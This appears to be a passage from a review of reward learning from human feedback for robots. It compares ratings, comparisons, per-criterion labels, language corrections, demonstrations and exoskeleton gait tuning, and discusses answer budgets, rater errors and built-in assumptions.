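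### Rating one clip at a time

In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, people watch a single clip and rate it "good" or "bad", or pick a value from a longer scale. This lets them report that two clips are both bad, not just which one is better.

To learn from ratings, the program has to estimate where each person draws the line. It adds up the predicted rewards in every clip and rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If the person called 30 of 100 clips good, the program puts the boundary between the 30th and 31st highest totals, so strict and lenient raters get different boundaries. For a clip with a rescaled total of $R$, the predicted chance of rating $i$ is

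$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(R-b_i)(R-b_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R-b_j)(R-b_{j+1})}}$$

where $b_i$ and $b_{i+1}$ are the lower and upper boundaries of that rating, and a higher $k$ means the program expects fewer errors. With a boundary at 0.5 and $k = 10$, a clip with a total of 0.8 has a 95% chance of the rating "good".

The 20 non-expert users in this study had only two ratings to choose from, so a rating gave no more information than a comparison, but people gave ratings faster. In the two tasks with a score, Cheetah and Swimmer, the robots trained on ratings did about as well as, or better than, those trained on comparisons. Results varied between people. One participant's ratings left Cheetah with a score below −10, while most runs ended above 20. The paper also reports that ratings were clearly better among the three most successful participants in each task, but this is weak evidence because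 those participants were picked by their results.

Participants also felt more successful with ratings, yet they liked the two methods equally. One preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

A longer scale might have helped. When one of the researchers rated clips of Cheetah, the robot learned better with three to seven ratings to choose from than with two or eight. The test used one expert and three runs per scale, so it doesn't show how many levels a non-expert can use consistently. With a simulated rater, longer scales improved training for Walker but worsened it for a four-legged robot.

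Ratings also become less informative as the robot improves. Once 90% of the clips are good, a rating carries less than half a bit of information on average, and it doesn't show which of two good clips is better. The researchers suggest using ratings early in training and comparisons for fine adjustments.

### Teaching a robot to catch a ball in a cup

In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues found that people taught a physical robot faster with comparisons than with ratings. They asked 30 people with little experience of robots to teach Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup attached to its hand. Pepper started from a demonstrated movement that missed.

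Half the participants gave each movement one to five stars. After every ten ratings, the program shifted the movement toward the versions with more stars. The other half watched two versions at a time, and the one they chose became the starting point for the next pair. A session ended after five catches in a row or 80 movements.

| Average per person | Stars | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Movements until the first catch | 36 | 19 |
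| Share of movements that ended in a catch | 18% | 30% |
| Length of the session | 6.5 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| Workload, from 1 to 5 | 1.91 | 2.06 |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant, but those in time and workload were not. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how usable they found the system or how satisfied they were, although 15 people per group are too few to reveal a small difference.

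Each comparison covered two movements, so the first catch took nine or ten comparisons, versus 36 star ratings. Those ratings could have carried up to 84 bits and the comparisons fewer than 10. Judging the two methods by how much information each answer can carry would therefore wrongly favor star ratings here.

One likely reason is that people changed what the stars meant. Several at first gave five stars when the ball came close to the cup, but after seeing a catch, they gave five stars only for catches. The same near miss could therefore get different ratings at different times. Nobody in the comparison group reported changing strategy, and a near miss is still better than a wide miss after the first catch.

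The two groups also used different learning programs, so Hindemith and colleagues ran both again, replacing people's feedback with camera measurements of the ball's distance from the cup. The star program then caught the ball in 25% of movements and the comparison program in 19%, so a better program doesn't explain why the comparison group did better. The researchers conclude that people are better at comparing than at rating. That is plausible, but the cameras gave the star program exact distances, while people had only five levels. Some of the star group's disadvantage may come from the coarse scale rather than from people's judgement.

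### Several answers about the same pair

Torne and colleagues still ask people to compare clips, but on each criterion separately. When a robot arm puts toast on a plate, one attempt may use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Someone giving an overall preference has to decide which fault is worse. With separate criteria, they can record both faults.

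The reward model is a vision-language model that receives the video and a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?" For criterion $l$, the chance that the person prefers attempt A is

$$P(A \succ B \mid l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A\mid l)-r(B\mid l))}}$$

where $r(A \mid l)$ is the attempt's score on that criterion. Because the criterion is text, annotators don't have to use the same words. For the toast task, they wrote 41 different labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics.

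The program scores each recorded attempt on every criterion and keeps the scores separate instead of combining them into one reward. It then trains the policy to imitate the recordings, with the scores written into the instruction. A score of 0 means average for the recordings, and 2 means two standard deviations better. A quick attempt with the fingers becomes an example of high speed and low hygiene. After training, a user can request high scores on both speed and hygiene.

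The table shows how often the physical arm succeeded, with 20 attempts per method on each task.

| Task | Separate criteria | One overall preference, same number of pairs | One overall preference, more pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 94% | 64% | 77% |
| Put toast on a plate | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 25% | 30% |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 43% | 19% |

Separate criteria averaged 75%, compared with 37% for the best alternative, which imitated the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts. The cube task favours separate criteria because an overall preference can't capture which bowl the user will choose later. Even without that task, the averages are 73% and 40%.

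The advantage also remains when measured by annotation time. Each label took a little over half as long as an overall preference, so the 1,477 toast labels took about as long as 800 overall preferences. The robot in the last column learned from 1,492 overall preferences, which took nearly twice as long to collect, and succeeded on only 10% of attempts. In a simulated test where a robot had to put two objects away in order, however, separate criteria led by only 84% to 79%, a difference that could be due to chance.

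The annotators' criteria changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, early labels were mostly about whether it made each fold at all, and later ones about wrinkles and alignment. If annotators give only overall preferences, a change like this can make early and late labels contradict each other, but labels about a named criterion remain usable. The paper describes the criteria for the shorts both as fixed in advance and as the annotators' own, so it's unclear how freely the annotators could change them.

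The paper doesn't measure workload or describe the annotators, though three of its authors helped collect the preferences. They knew what the robot could do and what kinds of criteria the reward model could use. A non-expert might take longer to name five criteria, or name only one.

### Do detailed questions tire people more?

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this with pictures of mushrooms in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. Each mushroom had six features, such as colour, smell and weight. They recruited 36 people online and split them into three groups of 12, who each answered 30 queries. The first group only chose the better mushroom. The second also said which mushroom was better on each feature. The third did both and described in words which features mattered.

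The descriptions let the program create extra training data. If someone says that only colour matters, the program can swap the two mushrooms' smells or weights and keep the same answer. With five features to swap in any combination, one answer can supply up to 31 more labelled pairs. This also multiplies errors, because the program treats any feature the person forgot to mention as irrelevant to that choice.

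Reward models trained on the most detailed answers were more accurate than those trained on the same number of plain comparisons, especially when only a few features mattered. People who judged every feature took significantly longer, were more frustrated and found their preferences harder to describe than people who only chose a mushroom. The group that also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in time, frustration or difficulty.

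Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that describing what matters feels more natural than judging every feature. But the group that wrote descriptions had to judge every feature too, so answering its questions was probably no less work. With only 12 different people in each group, some groups may also have had faster or more patient people.

The researchers also gave participants formulas for calculating how tasty a mushroom was, so participants didn't use their own preferences. Every relevant feature was in the list, but a robot's user may care about something that isn't, such as how startling a movement looks. A program can swap the colours of two mushrooms, but it can't easily swap the gentleness of two recorded movements.

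### Telling the robot what to change

A sentence such as "move farther from the stove" identifies both a feature and the direction in which it should change. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, University of Southern California, 2025) describes a way to learn a reward from such sentences. The user watches one movement and says how it should change.

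Before this, the program trains on pairs of movements with sentences that describe how they differ. It learns to represent each movement as a list of numbers, $\phi$, and each sentence as another list, $\psi$. The training makes $\psi$ point from the original movement toward the changed one. Adding the two lists therefore gives the position of an imagined, improved movement, $\phi + \psi$. The reward model trains on the assumption that the user prefers the improved movement to the original:

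$$P(\text{improved} \succ \text{original}) = \frac{e^{r(\phi+\psi)}}{e^{r(\phi+\psi)}+e^{r(\phi)}}$$

The program also uses what the person could have said but didn't. Suppose two numbers describe a movement, the first for distance from the stove and the second for speed, and the original movement is (0.2, 0.5). "Move farther from the stove" might change it to (1.2, 0.5), and "move faster" to (0.2, 1.5). If the person asks for more distance, the program assumes that they prefer the first result to the second. One sentence gives a comparison with the original movement and several more with alternatives. The reward model learns that distance is good and that it probably matters more to this person than speed.

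Ten people tried the method with a physical arm that had to pick up a spoon hanging above a stove without hitting a pan. They gave 20 sentences in one session and 20 comparisons in the other, and half the people started with sentences. After every five answers, they rated the movement that scored highest under the learned reward. These ratings were significantly higher with sentences over the whole session.

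People took 11.3% less time per query when they typed a sentence than when they compared two movements. They had only one movement to watch and didn't have to choose between two that looked almost the same. Typing times varied a lot because some people wrote long sentences. Speaking might be quicker. In the Pittsburgh study, people with paralysis could comment by voice, and they found comments less demanding than comparisons.

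The ten participants had mixed opinions of the effort involved. Nine called sentences time-efficient and one said the same of comparisons, but more found comparisons convenient (eight) than sentences (six). They had already taken part in another study with language feedback, so they may have been more comfortable with it than new users would be.

The method needs preparation that a user couldn't do alone. Hirota and colleagues recorded 321 movements and used a language model to help prepare 496 sentences about speed, distance from the pan and success at picking up the spoon. If a user mentions an object that wasn't in the training data, the robot may not understand. Most of the sentences also dealt with only one feature at a time, and a request such as "be careful around that stove" could mean that the arm should slow down or that it should stay away.

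### Showing the robot first

A demonstration contains a whole movement, so it can teach the robot several preferences at once, but it can also contain the person's mistakes. Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, starts with a demonstration to get a rough idea of the reward, then refines it with comparisons.

The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance from the goal and height above the table. Given demonstrations $\xi_1$ to $\xi_n$, the plausibility of a list of weights $w$ is

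$$P(w \mid \xi_1,\ldots,\xi_n) \propto \exp\left(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot \Phi(\xi_i)\right)$$

where $\Phi(\xi_i)$ lists the features of demonstration $i$, and $\beta$ is higher if the person is good at demonstrating. Suppose a demonstration scores 2 under one list of weights and 1 under another. With $\beta = 1$, the first list becomes 2.7 times as plausible as the second. Three such demonstrations make it 20 times as plausible, whether or not they show what the person wanted.

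In simulation, a program given one demonstration and 10 comparisons was as accurate as one given no demonstration and 20 to 35 comparisons, depending on the task. Adding two more demonstrations improved results on two tasks but worsened them on the robot arm task, where good demonstrations were harder to produce.

Fifteen people, six of whom had some experience in robotics, then taught a physical Fetch arm to reach a goal, avoid a block and stay low. With one system, they used a keyboard to steer the arm through five demonstrations. With DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 queries. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that both systems would learn about equally well from a simulated user.

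When real people used the two systems, they significantly preferred DemPref and the behaviour it produced. Many had struggled to steer the arm, and one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". The simulated user didn't have that problem, which probably explains why the two systems performed equally in simulation but not with people. In several cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations had learned to put so much weight on avoiding the block that it didn't try to reach the goal.

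However, participants didn't rate DemPref as significantly easier to use. The program took about 45 seconds to produce each query, or more than 11 minutes of waiting for 15 queries, and several people complained about this. One also found the queries hard to understand. The study compared DemPref only with demonstrations, so it can't show how many comparisons a real person's demonstration saves.

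### Correcting the robot while it moves

People can also push a robot's arm onto a better path. A program can treat this as a comparison in which the person prefers the corrected path to the original. The correction carries more information than a choice between two clips because the person has to supply the better path, but it can be ambiguous. If someone pushes an arm down to keep a cup near the table, the push may also bring the cup closer to a laptop, and the robot has to work out which change the person wanted.

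In an intervention, the person takes control, usually with a hand-held controller, when the robot is about to fail and shows it how to continue. This supplies an example for the exact situation where the robot needed help. The training runs in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* used interventions like these on a physical arm and averaged 63 minutes.

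Those 63 minutes require much more attention than an hour of occasional queries, when the person can look away in between. To prevent failures, they must watch almost all the time, even if they rarely step in. An arm moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 10 centimetres during a half-second reaction time, which may be enough to knock over a glass.

The person also has to be able to do the task through the controller. The people who struggled to steer the Fetch arm to a goal would probably find it hard to rescue a failing grasp. Pushing the arm takes less practice, but the person needs enough strength and reach and has to stand next to a moving robot. Someone who can't do either could still watch recordings of the same failures and choose between them.

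## What becomes possible when fewer answers are needed?

The number of answers people are willing to give largely determines what they can teach a robot. People have used 10 to 30 answers to adjust exoskeletons that already worked. Researchers have used 50 to 200 to teach simulated robots new movements, and one researcher used about 1,000 to teach a drone to fly loops.

### Ten to 30 answers: fitting an exoskeleton to its wearer

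Atalante is an exoskeleton with 12 motorized joints that move the legs of people who have difficulty walking. Engineers can calculate stable gaits for it in advance, but they have no formula for which gait is comfortable. Researchers often tune other exoskeletons to reduce the energy the wearer uses, but this doesn't help with Atalante because the wearer doesn't have to make any effort to walk.

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, tried to find the step length that each of three able-bodied people preferred among 15 values between 8 and 18 centimetres. Each person took 20 walks. They compared each walk only with the one before, saying which they liked more, because people found it hard to remember more than two walks at once. They could also ask for a longer or shorter step.

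The program estimates how much the wearer likes each step length and how uncertain each estimate is. Before each walk, it randomly draws one set of ratings that fits the answers so far and tries the step length with the highest rating. It often picks step lengths that are probably good, but sometimes tries one whose estimate is still very uncertain.

After the 20 walks, each person tried three step lengths that the program had rated high, average and low, without knowing which was which. All three people ranked them in the same order as the program, which would happen once in 216 times if they were guessing. But the test was easy, because it didn't compare the best step length with slightly shorter or longer ones.

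A year later, some of the same researchers increased the number of settings to six, including the width and height of each step and the tilt of the pelvis. Ten values per setting would give a million combinations, so in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) search along one line at a time. The program draws a random line through the best gait found so far and considers only gaits on that line and those the wearer has already tried or suggested.

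Six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton each spent about an hour trying 30 gaits, after an hour of setup. They then compared the gait the program predicted they would like best with four random ones, without being told the test had begun. Four people preferred the predicted gait every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one preferred it only once. The method seems to have worked for most of them, but one person may have got a gait they liked less than a random one.

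Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) asked for even fewer answers in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*. Eight healthy people walked on a treadmill in a lighter exoskeleton that helps move the thighs. Six numbers describe the strength and timing of its help. For each comparison, participants walked for 20 seconds with one setting, 5 seconds without help and 20 seconds with another setting. The researchers chose 12 comparisons after a pilot study, partly to avoid tiring people, and kept each walk short so people would remember both settings. The 12 comparisons took about nine minutes of walking.

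To check the results, the researchers had each person compare their learned setting with altered versions of it. Most people consistently chose their own, but the check failed for four of the eight when the researchers changed how quickly the help builds up to its peak. The paper's abstract still describes people's choices as consistent. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people notice the build-up less once the strength and timing of the peak are right. That is plausible, but 12 answers may also have been too few to learn this preference. Repeating the comparison several times could help tell these explanations apart. People who can't feel the difference would choose at random, while people with a wrongly learned setting would keep choosing the altered version.

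The answers seem to reflect something physical, since participants tended to choose settings that wasted less of the motors' power on resisting their leg movements.

None of the participants in these three studies had a walking impairment. In 2020, Tucker and colleagues planned to test people with paraplegia next and expected their preferences to differ.

### Why so few answers can be enough

These studies needed few answers because the exoskeletons had only a few settings to adjust. Choosing one of 15 step lengths takes 3.9 bits of information, and choosing one of the 40 candidate settings generated for each person in the hip study takes 5.3 bits. Twelve perfect answers can carry up to 12 bits. A neural reward model has much more to learn. The one Hejna and Sadigh used has three layers of 256 units, with over 130,000 connections between the layers.

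Similar settings also feel similar, so an answer about one setting provides information about others. The 2019 step-length program assumes that the wearer's liking for two step lengths $x$ and $x'$ has a correlation of

$$k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/(2\ell^2)}$$

where $\ell$ is 3 centimetres. Neighbouring step lengths are 0.7 centimetres apart, which gives a correlation of 0.97. The correlation is 0.61 for step lengths 3 centimetres apart and almost zero for the shortest and longest steps. One comparison therefore changes the estimates for several step lengths that the wearer hasn't tried.

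A finer set of values wouldn't necessarily help, because people may not notice such small steps. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents software for studies of this kind and restricts each setting to steps that people can notice. The software also gives less weight to suggestions than to comparisons, because someone may ask for a faster gait and then find it uncomfortable. It divides the difference between two gaits' ratings by a noise level, which is higher for suggestions, before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. If the ratings differ by 1, raising the noise level from 1 to 2 lowers the better gait's chance of being preferred from 73% to 62%.

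The Pepper and Fetch robots in the last section also needed few answers because they had less to learn. Pepper started from a demonstrated movement, and Fetch only had to learn how much a few known features mattered.

### Fifty to 200 answers: new movements in simulation

Lee and colleagues used PEBBLE to teach simulated robots movements that the benchmark had no reward for, and they answered the preference queries themselves. It took 50 queries to teach a backflip, 200 to teach leg waving, and 50 to teach a cart to swing a pole around. The policy controls every joint at every moment, so the answers had to shape a whole movement instead of adjusting a few settings.

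The researchers could also teach variations, such as waving a different leg or spinning in the opposite direction. These variations are better evidence than a single backflip that the answers guided the robot, because a robot might find one unusual movement by chance while exploring. But without success rates, it's unclear how often the same number of answers would work.

The researchers used another 200 queries to address a problem with the benchmark's own reward, which had given Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, the maximum score for walking on only one leg. When they trained Walker on their own preferences instead, it walked on both legs. A simulated teacher using the benchmark's formula would not have corrected the one-legged walk.

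### Fewer answers with a pre-trained reward model

Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained a reward model on related tasks, then compared it with PEBBLE using answers from the same expert. The expert trained two policies with each method at the same time. Skipped queries counted toward the budget.

| Simulated task | Queries per policy | Session for all four policies | PEBBLE's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a point to a goal | 36 | About 22 minutes | Worse than the pre-trained model |
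| Reach a goal with a jointed arm | 48 | About 28 minutes | Worse than the pre-trained model |
| Close a window | 64 | About 45 minutes | Failed |
| Close a door | 100 | About 1 hour | Partly succeeded |

The paper shows the shares of correct, wrong and skipped answers in a chart but gives no percentages. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the benchmark's reward. Hejna and Sadigh say that skips were not very frequent and that the answers were relatively accurate.

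On the window and door tasks, the expert had fewer queries to answer with the pre-trained model, skipped fewer of them, and made fewer mistakes. Near the end of training on the window task, one query from the pre-trained model showed a closed window and an open one, while PEBBLE's query showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. Pre-training had led the arm to touch objects earlier, which made the results easier to judge.

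Three more people who were familiar with robot learning taught the jointed arm, with 48 queries per policy. For them and for the expert, the pre-trained model did better than PEBBLE. The pre-trained model's performance fell when fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward, though this threshold is very rough because it comes from only four people. The arm's distance from the goal is a matter of fact, so disagreement is more likely to be a mistake here than in acrobatic flight, where an expert agreed with a formula on 60.7% of pairs.

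So few human answers were enough because a program had already supplied many labels. Before the expert answered 36 queries about the moving point, the program had supplied 4,000 labels for each of 16 other goals, or 64,000 in total. The reward model could therefore learn in advance that the task was to reach a location, and the expert's answers mainly had to show which one. A location is only two coordinates, so the task is more like adjusting an exoskeleton than teaching a backflip.

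### What the Franka experiments add

Hejna and Sadigh also tested their method on a physical Franka arm, but these results are little evidence of how well it works when people do the teaching. A program supplied the pre-training labels, 6,000 for each of 75 goals in the reaching task and 20,000 for each of 16 goals in the pushing task. The policies then learned the new goals in simulation, with budgets of 200 and 2,000 queries. A program almost certainly answered those queries too, because the paper's list of budgets marks four tasks as using human feedback and neither Franka task is among them.

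In the reaching task, the physical arm stopped about 6 centimetres from its target on average, compared with about 12 centimetres for PEBBLE. Both averages exceeded the 2.5 centimetres the researchers had set as the limit for success. In the block-pushing task, the average distances from both goals also exceeded the limit, which was 5 centimetres.

### About 1,000 answers: a drone that flies loops

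Merk and colleagues showed their annotator 1,064 pairs of clips of a simulated drone and collected 1,000 labels. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes, or about 16 seconds per pair. If each answer took 4 seconds, the annotator spent 71 minutes answering and about three and a half hours waiting. The program was set to refit the reward model every 400,000 steps in a run of 30 million, or about 75 times. The waiting would then have come in breaks of about three minutes, too short for the annotator to do much else.

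Their method uses five reward models and takes their disagreement into account when it predicts an answer:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the average predicted reward for clip A, $\sigma_A$ measures how much the models disagree about it, and $\Phi$ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. If the average reward is 2 for A and 1 for the other clip, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 92% when both values of $\sigma$ are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. An unexpected answer therefore produces a smaller loss when the models were unsure. The drone also gets extra reward for trying movements that the models disagree about.

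With 1,000 answers from a simulated teacher, this method reached 88% of the score of a drone trained on the reward formula, compared with 55% for a simpler preference method. Each average came from only three runs, and the scores varied widely, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The policy trained on the annotator's labels then flew continuous loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. Policies trained on the formula and on simulated answers also flew the loops, including one trained with the simpler method. Human labels can therefore be enough to train a policy for the manoeuvre, but these flights don't show that they work better than the formula or simulated answers.

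The researchers also used human preferences to teach the drone a vertical figure-eight without changing the training settings, and the real drone flew that as well. This is stronger evidence for the method because nobody had written a reward for this new behaviour. The drone trained in simulation, so nobody had to watch a real one crash while it learned.

Merk and colleagues say the result shows how non-experts could teach robots new skills. But the person who labelled the loops had also designed the reward formula for them, and the paper reports no tests with independent annotators. A non-expert might need to give more answers, or might not want to spend almost five hours teaching a drone one manoeuvre.

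### What smaller budgets change

When a robot needs only a few answers, one person can teach it a personal preference. In the 2020 exoskeleton study, the predicted best step lengths ranged from 8.4 to 17.7 centimetres, almost the full range available. One person preferred gaits in which the pressure under the feet stayed almost directly below the body's centre of mass, while another preferred gaits in which the two moved well apart. Averaging answers from many people would have hidden these differences. Asking each person for 700 comparisons would have been impractical because each walk took almost two minutes.

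People can also correct a failing reward more easily while the robot is still learning. Suppose a person notices after 100 answers that the robot has found a trick like Walker's one-legged gait. Twenty new answers favouring a normal walk would make up 17% of the labels. After 25,000 answers, the same 20 would make up less than 0.1%, and the reward model might barely change. Hejna and Sadigh's human experiments collected answers in batches of 6 to 10, so the person could see the effect of earlier answers before giving many more. But this helps only if the person notices the problem, and the people judging OpenAI's grasping robot didn't.

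Needing fewer answers also makes studies with non-experts more practical. If 30 people each tried two methods and every session took as long as the drone's, the study would take 283 hours of their time. With nine-minute sessions like those in the hip study, it would take nine hours. Preparation can still take a long time. Each person in the 2020 exoskeleton study needed an hour of setup, so halving the number of walks would have shortened the two-hour appointment by only a quarter.

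Researchers could use the time saved to recruit more participants. The exoskeleton studies had between three and eight people each, too few to estimate how often the methods fail.

### Why each wrong answer matters more

A method that needs very few answers has little chance to recover from a mistake. Suppose a wearer has to find the best of 16 settings, and each query rules out half of those left, so four correct answers are enough. But if 10% of answers are wrong, the chance that all four are right is 66%, and a mistake on the first query rules out the best setting.

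Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the chance of success to 89%, provided the mistakes are independent, but it would also raise the number of answers from 4 to 12. The exoskeleton programs don't rule out settings completely after one answer, so later comparisons can correct an earlier mistake, though this still takes some extra answers.

Mistakes in people's answers limit how far a budget can shrink. An expert who rarely makes mistakes may need almost no extra answers, while a non-expert needs some to make up for errors. A minimum budget measured with an error-free simulated teacher doesn't include these extra answers.

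### How the starting assumptions affect the result

With few answers, the robot's behaviour also depends more on what the designers built in. Suppose that, after training on earlier tasks, a robot starts with the assumption that a user is 1,000 times as likely to prefer doors closed gently as to prefer them closed quickly. This user prefers speed. If each kind of user would choose the clip that suits them 73% of the time, each answer in favour of speed makes that preference 2.7 times as likely as before, relative to gentleness. The user needs to give seven such answers to overcome the starting assumption. If the starting ratio were a million to one, the user would need to give 14.

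Wrong answers make an assumption harder to overcome because each one cancels out a right one. If the user gives 12 answers and one is wrong, the effect is the same as ten right answers, which is enough to overcome the weaker assumption but not the stronger one. With 700 answers and the same share of mistakes, neither assumption would matter.

In Hejna and Sadigh's door task, pre-training favoured grasping the handle over slamming into the door. Someone who wanted the door closed quickly would have to use some of their few answers to undo that preference.

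Exoskeletons have built-in assumptions too. In the hip study, the help for moving the leg backward could peak only between 10% and 20% of the way through each walking cycle. All eight people ended up near the early end, averaging 10.9%. Some of them might have preferred an even earlier peak, but the program's range didn't include one.

The hip study also assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the six settings. With such a reward, if a little more strength is better, the maximum strength is best. The reward therefore can't represent a preference for medium strength, however many answers the person gives. Ramella and colleagues acknowledge this assumption as a limitation. A more flexible reward could represent that preference, but would probably take more than 12 answers to learn.

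Researchers can check how much the answers contributed by also testing the robot without them, as *Residual Reward Models* did in simulation with the starting reward alone. When the goal is a matter of taste, the user could compare the robot's behaviour before and after training without knowing which is which. If they can't tell the difference or prefer the earlier behaviour, the robot hasn't learned what they want, even though giving fewer answers saved them time.
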